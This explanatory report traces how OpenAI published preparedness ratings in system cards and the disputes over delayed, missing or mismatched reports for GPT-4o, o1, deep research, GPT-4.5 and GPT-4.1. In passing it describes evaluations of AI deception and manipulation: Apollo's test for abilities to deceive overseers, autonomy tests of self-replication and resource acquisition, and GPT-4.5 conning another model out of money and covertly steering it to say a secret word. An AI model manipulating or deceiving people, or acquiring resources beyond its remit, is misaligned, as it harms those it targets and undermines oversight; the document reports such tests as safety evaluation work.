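# How OpenAI has reported its preparedness determinations, and the disputes over missing, late and incomplete safety reports

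## What a preparedness determination is and what OpenAI promised to publish

A preparedness determination is a decision by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, about whether an AI model has reached a danger level that calls for stronger safeguards or for holding the model back. OpenAI makes the decision after testing its most capable models for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into protected computer networks. The term comes from the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI adopted in December 2023 to govern these tests. The public learns of a determination mainly through a system card, a safety report that OpenAI publishes for a model or product.

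OpenAI published its first table of risk levels in August 2024. Critics have since objected that it released some models without a system card, and that other cards arrived late or described a different version of the model. The strength of these objections depends partly on what OpenAI had promised. It made its early promises in its Preparedness Framework and in two sets of voluntary commitments, one through the White House in July 2023 and one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

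### The system card

System cards are older than the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI explained them in June 2023 to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was asking how to hold AI developers to account. In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI said it publishes system cards "for new AI systems that we deploy". It had published two by then, for the language model GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2.

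OpenAI chose to report on the system and not only on the model, which is the trained network. The system also includes the rules for the model's use, the controls on who has access and the monitoring for abuse. The same model can do more or less damage depending on these measures, so OpenAI argued that a report on the model alone would usually leave out too much. It added that outsiders could reasonably expect information on these topics. The cards were to describe the system's limitations and risks, with examples of its behaviour, and the steps OpenAI had taken in response. They began as general safety documentation, and OpenAI added the formal risk decision later.

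In an October update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) reported that it had published system cards for DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's ability to read images before making either available in ChatGPT. It did not state a rule that every card must be published before release.

### From tests to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced the procedure. The Preparedness team, which designs and runs the tests, first tests a model without safety measures to see the worst it can do. The team uses prompts tailored to the dangerous task and versions of the model trained further for a particular misuse. It then repeats the tests with safeguards in place. OpenAI promised to run such tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power used for a model more than doubled.

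The team compiles its findings in a monthly report for the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The leadership appoints the group's members from across OpenAI, in consultation with the board. The group weighs the evidence, and its chair sends the case to the leadership with proposed next steps. The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group has no veto, and under the beta framework the leadership may also decide without it.

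OpenAI kept this chain when it revised the policy in April 2025. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The committee can also delay a major release until the company resolves any safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

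In the last step, OpenAI publishes a summary of the results and the determination in the system card. Outsiders can normally see only this step. Outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, have contributed evidence by testing OpenAI's models, but they have no part in the decision under the framework. Microsoft had a more direct role under a separate arrangement. In its October 2023 update, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved either company's releases above a certain capability threshold, with GPT-4 as the first eligible model.

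By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### The beta framework's levels and scorecard

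The 2023 framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to act, acquire resources and improve itself without human direction. The table summarizes the four levels OpenAI defined for each category. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

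| Category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Useful to attackers only for tasks such as translation | Makes operators much more efficient, for example saving more than 2x time on key tasks | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or executes a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Develops working zero-day exploits across all software, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
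| CBRN | No more useful than textbooks or search engines | Meaningfully helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps anyone with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a novel one | Helps anyone create a known threat, enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel one, or completes the production cycle without people |
| Persuasion | Comparable to a low-quality article | Comparable to typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Comparable to a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
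| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on instruction | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in a small project | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates on its own, escapes OpenAI's security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

Some of these definitions are easier to test than others. Researchers can time a programmer with and without a model's help, but it is much less clear what experiment would show that a model persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI called its estimates of the levels from medium to critical speculative and expected to revise them.

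The scorecard was a table for recording the results, with one row for each category, a row for "unknown unknowns", and columns for the risk level before and after safety measures. The level before safety measures was to guide how tightly OpenAI secured the model against theft. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safety measures, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. A single category above the limit was enough to trigger the restriction. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described the same two-stage scoring when the 27-page document came out.

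The score after safeguards depends on both the model and how OpenAI releases it. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might be an effective safeguard, so a model with high-risk abilities could in principle reach selected customers with a score of medium. Readers who see only the score after safeguards therefore cannot tell how capable the model is.

OpenAI included a made-up scorecard to show the format. In it, persuasion and model autonomy fell from medium to low after safeguards, and the remaining rows were low throughout. Each row had a short list of tests under it, with letters in place of most of the numbers. The CBRN entry compared the quality of the instructions that trained biologists wrote for developing a biological agent with a search engine alone and with a search engine plus GPT. The cybersecurity entry measured whether the model helped people do better in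 a hacking contest. The format paired each risk level with specific tests, comparisons and results, roughly what an outside reader would need to question the level.

### Whether the framework promised publication

In the beta framework, OpenAI did not promise to publish its determinations. Under the heading "Internal visibility", it promised to document its reports and decisions and make them visible to the board and within the company, with redactions where research was compartmentalised. It also promised to update the scorecard frequently, but did not say that anyone outside the company would see it.

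The same document gives an example of this process. The Preparedness team raises a newly trained model's risk rating for persuasion to high. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, the leadership agrees to a safeguards plan, and the board lets the decision stand. Further tests put the risk after safeguards at medium, an outside audit confirms the result, and the model is ready for release. OpenAI described these steps without mentioning publication.

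Two passages are weak evidence to the contrary. In one, OpenAI listed system cards among the existing safety processes that the framework would "augment". In the other, it presented the framework as one more way of meeting its White House commitments, which include public reports. Readers could reasonably expect scorecards to appear in system cards, and scorecards did appear there from August 2024, but that expectation rested on the company's practice and on its promises outside the framework.

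The framework provided for qualified, independent third parties to audit the scorecard tests, either by reproducing the findings or by reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often to hold audits, and the leadership or the board could also request one. OpenAI did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, and its worked example included the proviso "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, was broadly favourable but called for a stronger commitment to external evaluation, and identified the audit clause as the only relevant provision.

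### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first outside promise concerned individual releases. On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the company's safety evaluations, limitations that affect appropriate use, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Companies have to report evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as they can responsibly disclose them.

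The phrase "within scope" is the hardest part of the promise to interpret. The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and list GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of models to exceed. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O’Brien considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable. But "current" can be read in two ways. If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and almost any later model that clearly beats GPT-4 and its contemporaries is in scope, including a cheap one. If it means the time of each model's release, a model is in scope only if it outperforms everything already on the market, which excludes many commercially important models. On either reading, a model that OpenAI uses only internally falls outside the reporting promise, which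 covers public releases.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. This condition began to matter in practice when California's reporting law took effect in January 2026.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The second promise defined frontier models more broadly but was less specific about reports. OpenAI was one of 16 organisations that made the commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The document defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced models, so it covers a model that only equals its best rivals. The main commitment was to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France, and OpenAI had already published one. In a safety update on the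 day of the announcement, OpenAI (2024) said the commitments aligned with steps it had taken.

The signatories also affirmed, as one of several best practices, that they would publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The wording closely follows the White House text but omits the phrase about all new significant releases and the list of contents. A separate paragraph calls for public transparency about how companies assess and manage risks. Companies may withhold information if disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share more detail with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, as appropriate. The UK government's press release summarised the promise as public transparency on the companies' "approaches" to safety. A company could satisfy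 that version with a good policy document and few reports on particular models.

### What the promises left to OpenAI

These texts set a deadline only for publishing a safety framework, not for reporting on a model, so a company could publish a system card months after the release without breaking the letter of either set of commitments. The White House list comes closest to setting minimum contents for a report, but a company could cover every item on it without stating a risk level, giving the scores behind that level or identifying the version it tested.

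There is also no body to decide which releases count, so OpenAI has judged for itself whether a release was "significant" and whether a model was at the frontier. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that the commitments lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* argued for specific timelines, auditing and monitoring.

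OpenAI gradually narrowed its description of which releases get system cards. In June 2023 it said it published them for new AI systems that it deployed. By February 2025, in its update for the Paris summit, the cards were for "new frontier AI systems". Two months later, in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a submission to an international reporting scheme, OpenAI wrote that it "typically" releases cards for significant releases that advance the frontier of capabilities or present new risks. A new model that is cheaper and faster than its predecessors, but no more capable or dangerous, would have received a card under the 2023 description but need not receive one under the HAIP description.

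## The first scorecards, and reports that came late or described another version, 2024 to February 2025

The first preparedness scorecard appeared on August 8, 2024, in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). GPT-4o takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text, images or speech. By late February 2025 OpenAI had also published scorecards for o1-preview and o1, two models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for o3-mini, a smaller and faster model of the same kind. It had also published them for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, and deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. The table shows OpenAI's ratings in the beta framework's four categories.

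| Release | Persuasion | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| o1-preview | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o1 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Operator | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

A model's highest category rating set its overall rating, so all six count as medium overall. The beta framework allowed the release of models rated medium or lower. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of OpenAI's safety practices, concluded in a 2024 commentary also titled *GPT-4o System Card* that the medium thresholds did not matter at all and that the high ones were "alarmingly high". He was right that a medium rating could not block a release, but OpenAI did respond to medium ratings with extra precautions, such as closer monitoring for biological misuse.

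The published scorecards were simpler than the beta framework's template. For example, the one in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) has only four rows, with a single level in each.

### GPT-4o and the persuasion tests

GPT-4o's persuasion rating determined its overall rating. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of the model's text and voice separately, using thresholds it had set before seeing the results.

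In the text study, OpenAI measured how far people's opinions on selected political topics moved after they read an article by GPT-4o or talked with a GPT-4o chatbot, and compared these shifts with the effect of articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI material was no more persuasive than the human articles, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI therefore judged that the text version "marginally" crossed from low into medium risk.

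OpenAI changed the method for the voice study. It asked more than 3,800 people, in US states where three election forecasters considered the Senate race safe for one party, about a hypothetical choice between parties, and asked again a week later. Some participants heard a recorded clip by GPT-4o or by a person, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. The AI clips shifted opinions 78% as much as the human clips, and the AI conversations 65% as much as the human ones. After a week the effects had almost vanished. OpenAI reported them as 0.8% for AI conversations and -0.72% for AI clips. It then played participants clips supporting the opposite view, to undo any remaining influence. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk for persuasion.

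OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion, based on a medium rating for text and a low rating for voice. It rated the other three categories low. The overall rating is the highest category rating, not an average, so GPT-4o was medium overall. That rating depended on a text study in which GPT-4o beat the human writers in a quarter of the comparisons. The Safety Advisory Group described the persuasion result as "borderline" when it recommended these levels.

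An outsider can follow this reasoning but cannot check whether the results crossed the thresholds, because OpenAI did not publish the thresholds alongside the results. It also left out the number of people in the text study and the size of GPT-4o's lead in the three comparisons it won. The framework defines medium as comparable to typical human writing, but this does not make the threshold clear, because a voice that shifted people's opinions 78% as much as a human recording might also fit that definition, and OpenAI rated it low.

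The low ratings had more straightforward support. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 172 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. With ten attempts at each, GPT-4o solved 19% of the challenges at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It often began with a sensible plan but did not change course when the plan failed.

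To test model autonomy, OpenAI gave GPT-4o tasks a model would need to master to copy itself or acquire resources, such as setting up another language model on a rented server. GPT-4o failed all 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. A few attempts passed the automatic grader, but staff who read the logs found that the model had not done the job. In one case it had started a web server as instructed but ignored the requirement to run a language model on it. GPT-4o also solved 19% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and failed all ten trials on machine-learning engineering tasks from METR.

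The third low rating on the GPT-4o scorecard covered only biological threats, although the framework's category was CBRN. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating such a threat with the help of the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. It showed the results in a chart and concluded that the model did not help enough to warrant a medium rating.

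METR and Apollo Research ran their own tests after OpenAI had released the text version of GPT-4o. METR ran an agent based on GPT-4o on 86 long tasks and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo looked for the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers, and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could do so with catastrophic results. Stein-Perlman called the outside tests better than nothing but wrote that tests before deployment would have been much better. He had complained earlier that OpenAI was not publishing its scorecard, and he had not known whether the card would contain one until it came out.

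### The reasoning models o1-preview and o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and its system card on September 12, 2024. A news item from the time, *OpenAI rates its new model "medium" risk*, described the model's medium rating as the company's first, although GPT-4o had received one five weeks earlier. The medium rating for CBRN was new. OpenAI explained in later cards that this rating meant the model could help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce a known biological threat.

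METR tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini for autonomy and AI research skills and found that neither surpassed the best public model it had evaluated. It also said that it could not confidently set an upper limit on the two models' abilities, which is a weaker conclusion than "low risk". A model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right prompt or tools.

The full o1 followed on December 5, and OpenAI gave it the same four ratings. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the published scores showed little improvement over o1-preview in persuasion and essentially none on the radiological and nuclear tests. OpenAI responded to the medium ratings by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse some requests for political persuasion, and increasing its monitoring. The lack of improvement soon led to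 a dispute about which version of o1 OpenAI had tested.

### Operator and o3-mini

OpenAI built its Operator agent on GPT-4o and carried over that model's ratings for persuasion (medium) and cybersecurity (low) instead of testing the agent in those categories. It reasoned that Operator's only new ability was to browse by looking at a screen and using a keyboard and mouse, and that this could plausibly affect only two of its tests. It reran those two, which measured whether the agent could help automate biological laboratory work and whether it could acquire resources.

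Operator succeeded on 1% of the laboratory tasks, and OpenAI rated it low for CBRN. The 1% is hard to reconcile with the supporting table, which shows three tasks that OpenAI called representative. Operator passed them two, zero and ten times out of ten, an average of 40%, and OpenAI did not explain how the whole set came to 1%. Operator failed because it read the screen as an image and kept making mistakes with long strings of letters, such as DNA sequences.

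The resource tests had a similar pattern. Operator registered with a cloud provider and started a powerful rented computer in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed prompts. It never completed the other two main tasks, which involved coding and command-line work. OpenAI required strong results on all three before raising the rating, so it kept autonomy at low. The task-by-task table gives readers enough detail to dispute that rule. Few other ratings from this period came with that much detail.

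In its o3-mini system card, published eight days later, OpenAI (2025) gave a medium rating for model autonomy for the first time, citing the model's better coding and research engineering. o3-mini still did poorly on tests of open-ended machine-learning research, an ability required for a high rating.

The CBRN evidence was much broader than it had been for GPT-4o. OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare answers from several models with those of human experts. They rated the answers from a version of o3-mini without safety training above those of both o1 and the human experts for accuracy, clarity and ease of execution. Ten radiological and nuclear specialists held 123 conversations with that version and rated 61 low, 54 medium and eight high. Other expert reviewers then lowered all eight high ratings to medium or low. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini could help experts but could not replace the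 laboratory skills that novices lack.

The cybersecurity rating for o3-mini stayed at low. With twelve attempts at each task, the model solved 21% of the college-level capture-the-flag tasks and 21% of the professional-level ones. The Safety Advisory Group gave the model the same levels after safeguards as before, "to err on the side of caution".

### Deep research

Deep research was the first OpenAI release rated medium in all four categories, and the first rated medium in cybersecurity. It ran on an early version of o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the launched model solved 55% of the college-level and 47% of the professional-level hacking challenges without web access, and 91% and 70% with it.

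Much of that difference came from the model finding answers online. When OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions, the remaining gap was within the margin of error. The scores without browsing were already high enough for the medium rating.

OpenAI did not publish the professional-level score separating low from medium, but these figures suggest it was probably between o3-mini's 21% and deep research's 47%. This estimate is rough because the boundary may combine several scores, and such results are only "indicators" for the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a judgement after looking at the data more closely. OpenAI added that these contests leave out much of real hacking, such as evading defenders and chaining many weaknesses together, and that it did not think the release posed a significant cybersecurity risk to the public.

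The CBRN section contained the strongest warning of the period. Several tests suggested that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have meant a high rating. Experts from the company Signature Science examined 31 scenarios for designing new threats and found none that reached that level. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, deep research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it. In 2024, GPT-4o had scored 69% on a test of the same kind, based on its most common answer over ten attempts, and had received a low rating. Such similar scores can hardly explain why the two models were rated differently.

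For autonomy, the deciding result was 68% on SWE-bench Verified, about 20 points above o1. For persuasion, human graders judged deep research's arguments more convincing than a randomly chosen human argument roughly 80 to 90% of the time. OpenAI kept the rating at medium and noted that a slow, expensive model with strict usage limits would be a poor tool for mass persuasion. It also said it was reconsidering how it assessed persuasion, because real influence campaigns depend not only on good arguments but also on repetition, personal targeting and distribution.

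### How late the reports were

Four of the six releases came out on the same day as their system cards. GPT-4o and deep research did not.

| Release | Launch | System card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | 0 |
| Operator | January 23, 2025 | January 23, 2025 | 0 |
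| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 0 |
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 |

The best defense of the GPT-4o delay is that OpenAI released the model in stages, starting with text, but this explains only the delay for voice mode. The card mainly covers voice mode, which was still in a limited trial in August, so a report on it could reasonably wait until that testing was further along. People had been using the text version since May, and it was the riskier of the two by OpenAI's own measurements, since only text crossed into medium.

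OpenAI said that it ran its preparedness tests throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The card does not make clear whether this means the launch in May or the later launch of the voice mode. If it means the May launch, OpenAI already had the results for text and could have published them then. Otherwise, the final sweep came after the public had begun using the model.

The dates of the outside testing raise the same difficulty. In its 2025 report to the G7 reporting scheme, OpenAI wrote that outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment". According to the card, this access ran from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI's description fits the voice mode, but the text version came out about ten weeks after the testing began and about six weeks before it ended. The news article *OpenAI's GPT-4o* (Crowley, 2024) blurred this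 distinction by saying the card showed how OpenAI had tested the model before its May launch.

OpenAI was more explicit about its reason with deep research. It said it had completed safety tests, preparedness evaluations and internal reviews before making the feature available to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals. It then "took the time before broadening the release" to do more manual and automated testing for certain risks. Staged access improves safety because fewer people can misuse a new system, and the company can fix problems before most users see it.

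But Pro was a commercial subscription, and paying for one does not make someone a trusted party as the beta framework uses the term. For 23 days, Pro customers could use a product for which OpenAI had published no risk rating. The extra testing is a good reason to delay the wider release and add results to the card later, but a weaker reason to publish nothing about the evaluations OpenAI had finished before February 2.

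The timing mattered more because the card contained the first medium rating in cybersecurity and the warning about biological threats. OpenAI wrote that informing the world about the improved hacking abilities, "including through this card", was a necessary part of preparing for high risk. By that reasoning, the information was useful from the day customers could use the product.

A limited release need not delay the report. Operator also began as a research preview for a small group, and *Analyzing OpenAI Operator*, a review of its launch, notes that Pro subscribers got it first. OpenAI published Operator's card the day it launched. The White House commitments, which OpenAI cited in the GPT-4o card, set no deadline for reports.

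### The dispute over which o1 OpenAI had tested

The o1 card was on time, but readers soon noticed that its results for o1 were often worse than those for o1-preview, the model o1 was replacing. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, asked on social media what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the results did not come from the released version. OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before the end of training, which was not as good at following instructions. Roon said the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way" and was not sure why the company had not communicated this better.

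The fullest objection came from thezvi, who had drafted a review of the card before realising that many of the scores were for a different model. He complained that OpenAI had labelled the results as o1's and published them alongside o1, when the tests were meant to check whether o1 was safe to release. He also asked what the ratings meant for o1 pro, a more powerful version of o1. On December 11 he sent OpenAI his draft and asked which parts of the card applied to the released models. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13.

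His title overstates the case, because Roon's replies concerned the preparedness results and some of the other benchmarks, and do not show that every test in the card used an older version. He also wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final o1, when it had worked with an earlier checkpoint, as the card disclosed. But he was right that readers could not reliably match the preparedness scores to the model on sale, which was the main problem.

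Asked why OpenAI had not rerun the tests, Roon said that progress was so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness tests were there to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. That second point is a reason to rerun them, because the released version was more capable than the tested one, and low scores on the older checkpoint could miss an ability that the final model had. The low scores would have been reassuring if the tested version had been the more capable one. OpenAI already described its preparedness results as a lower bound on what a model could do, and testing a weaker version lowers that bound further.

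METR's work on o1 suggests how large the effect could be. With software adapted to the model, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR estimated that roughly 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. Following instructions better could remove some of these failures without any new knowledge or reasoning ability. METR did not consider the result a good upper bound on o1's abilities.

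More complete testing of an up-to-date version might not have changed OpenAI's decision. thezvi thought o1 might deserve medium in more categories, but would have been surprised by a high rating. Under the beta framework, a move from low to medium in cybersecurity or autonomy would not have stopped the release. He was more worried about the precedent, because incomplete testing of an outdated version could one day lead OpenAI to rate a high-risk model as medium.

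### The US and UK institutes' test of o1

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes had jointly tested o1 before its release, separately from OpenAI's own evaluations. They gave OpenAI their findings before the launch and published them on December 18, 2024, 13 days after it. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows o1's scores next to those of the best comparison model in each test.

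| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

In the US hacking test, o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. The US institute found o1 generally comparable to the best of the other models in biology. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings. The institutes concluded that o1 performed largely as well as the comparison models, apart from its advantage in cryptography.

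That conclusion applies only to the version the institutes tested. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described it as an early version that did not have all the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. It had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. This matters most when a model works as an agent and has to write exact commands, because it may know how to break into a system and still fail by writing a command incorrectly.

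The institutes adjusted their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, and the scores in the table reflect these changes. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. Their description closely matches Roon's remark that the earlier checkpoint was worse at following instructions, but neither account shows that OpenAI and the institutes tested the same checkpoint.

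The scores do not show how much the formatting problems lowered them. The version they tested nearly equalled the best comparison model in general reasoning but fell well behind it in software engineering, as one would expect if it could think through a problem but struggled with the tools. Yet it also nearly equalled the best model at improving machine-learning systems, which is agent work too. Measuring the effect of the formatting problems would have required running the same tests on the released o1.

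The joint test could not confirm OpenAI's low rating for o1 in cybersecurity or model autonomy because the institutes had used different tasks, had not assigned levels under the Preparedness Framework, and had tested an early version. The reports on o1's capabilities available in December 2024, from OpenAI, METR and two governments, all relied at least partly on versions that the public never used.

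OpenAI was more precise in the o3-mini card eight weeks later, which listed the tests run on a near-final checkpoint and those run on the launched model. The outside testers and two persuasion studies with human participants had used the near-final checkpoint, and all other evaluations had used the final model. OpenAI described the difference between the two as small improvements from further training on the same base model, and judged that the earlier results remained valid. Of the four ratings, only the one for persuasion relied on OpenAI's own tests of an earlier checkpoint, though readers still had to trust OpenAI's judgment that the later changes were too small to matter.

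## GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, two models OpenAI said were not frontier models

The disputes over GPT-4o and o1 were about when a report came out and which version of the model it covered. With GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, critics and OpenAI began to argue about whether the company owes the public a report on a model that is not at the frontier.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and to developers who pay to use its models in their own software through its API. It was the company's largest model at the time, and unlike o1 it answered without first working through the problem in writing. OpenAI published its system card the same day. Less than seven weeks later, it released GPT-4.1 without a card. The company said neither was a frontier model, and gave this as its reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1.

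### GPT-4.5's ratings

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model medium for CBRN and persuasion, low for cybersecurity and model autonomy, and therefore medium overall. OpenAI ran automated preparedness tests during training and a final round on the launched model, which avoided the main problem with the o1 card. METR had access only to an earlier checkpoint, for seven days.

GPT-4.5's low ratings are easy to defend. With twelve attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 53% at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI had rated o3-mini low even though it solved 21% at both college and professional level. GPT-4.5 also solved 38% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 30 percentage points less than deep research. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 50% reliability, and placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

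The CBRN evidence was more mixed. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored 72%, the same as deep research. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored 18%, compared with 42% for the median expert. OpenAI justified the medium rating as it had o1-preview's, by saying the model could help experts.

GPT-4.5 stood out in persuasion. In one test it played a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which had been given an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, more often than any other model tested, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. In another test it had to get GPT-4o to use a secret word without arousing suspicion. It succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 24% for deep research. OpenAI called these results state of the art. They are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.5 could persuade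 people, because the target in both tests was another language model.

OpenAI also did less new adversarial testing than for some earlier releases. It reused difficult prompts from its work on o3-mini and deep research, arguing that models still failed many of them, and did not ask people to attack GPT-4.5 directly. GPT-4.5 gave acceptable answers to 51% of one set of prompts and 46% of the other, compared with 63% and 68% for o1.

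### The sentence OpenAI removed

In the first version of the card, OpenAI (2025) opened the preparedness section with "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". In the same sentence, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest language model and said it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. OpenAI reasoned that GPT-4.5 introduced no new frontier capabilities compared with the reasoning models, and scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most preparedness tests.

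Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that the sentence was missing from the card linked in the launch announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published the sentence alongside the model and deleted it hours later, for unclear reasons. According to VentureBeat, however, the first version of the card leaked before the announcement, and the official card never contained the sentence. Lambert's account fits VentureBeat's better, since he saw the original card before OpenAI's livestream.

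An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the line was not accurate. The line made claims about both the model's frontier status and its efficiency, and the reported explanation does not make clear which was wrong.

The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. In *On GPT-4.5*, thezvi explained that the claim mattered because OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models. During the livestream, OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 as at the frontier of unsupervised learning, the kind of training that mainly gives a model its general knowledge. thezvi accepted OpenAI's finding that the model posed no new risks, but he wanted the company to state that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and that any future model that used more computing power than its predecessors would automatically count as one.

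Such a rule would be clearer than a judgement about capability, though outsiders could apply it only if OpenAI disclosed how much computing power it had used. It would have covered GPT-4.5 but might well not have covered GPT-4.1, which OpenAI sold as a cheaper and faster replacement.

Lambert also considered GPT-4.5 a frontier model because it was the largest model the public had been able to try, although he found its improvements hard to see. OpenAI's original sentence makes more sense if "frontier" refers to dangerous capabilities, where GPT-4.5 mostly trailed the reasoning models, except in persuasion. The wording had little practical effect in February because OpenAI published the ratings anyway.

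### GPT-4.1's release without a card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, with two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. All three were available only through the API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reported major gains over GPT-4o in coding and following instructions. The models could take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, up from 128,000 for GPT-4o.

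OpenAI announced in the same post that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14 because GPT-4.1 matched or outperformed it on many key capabilities at much lower cost. Developers who switched to GPT-4.1 would move from a model with a published preparedness determination to one without.

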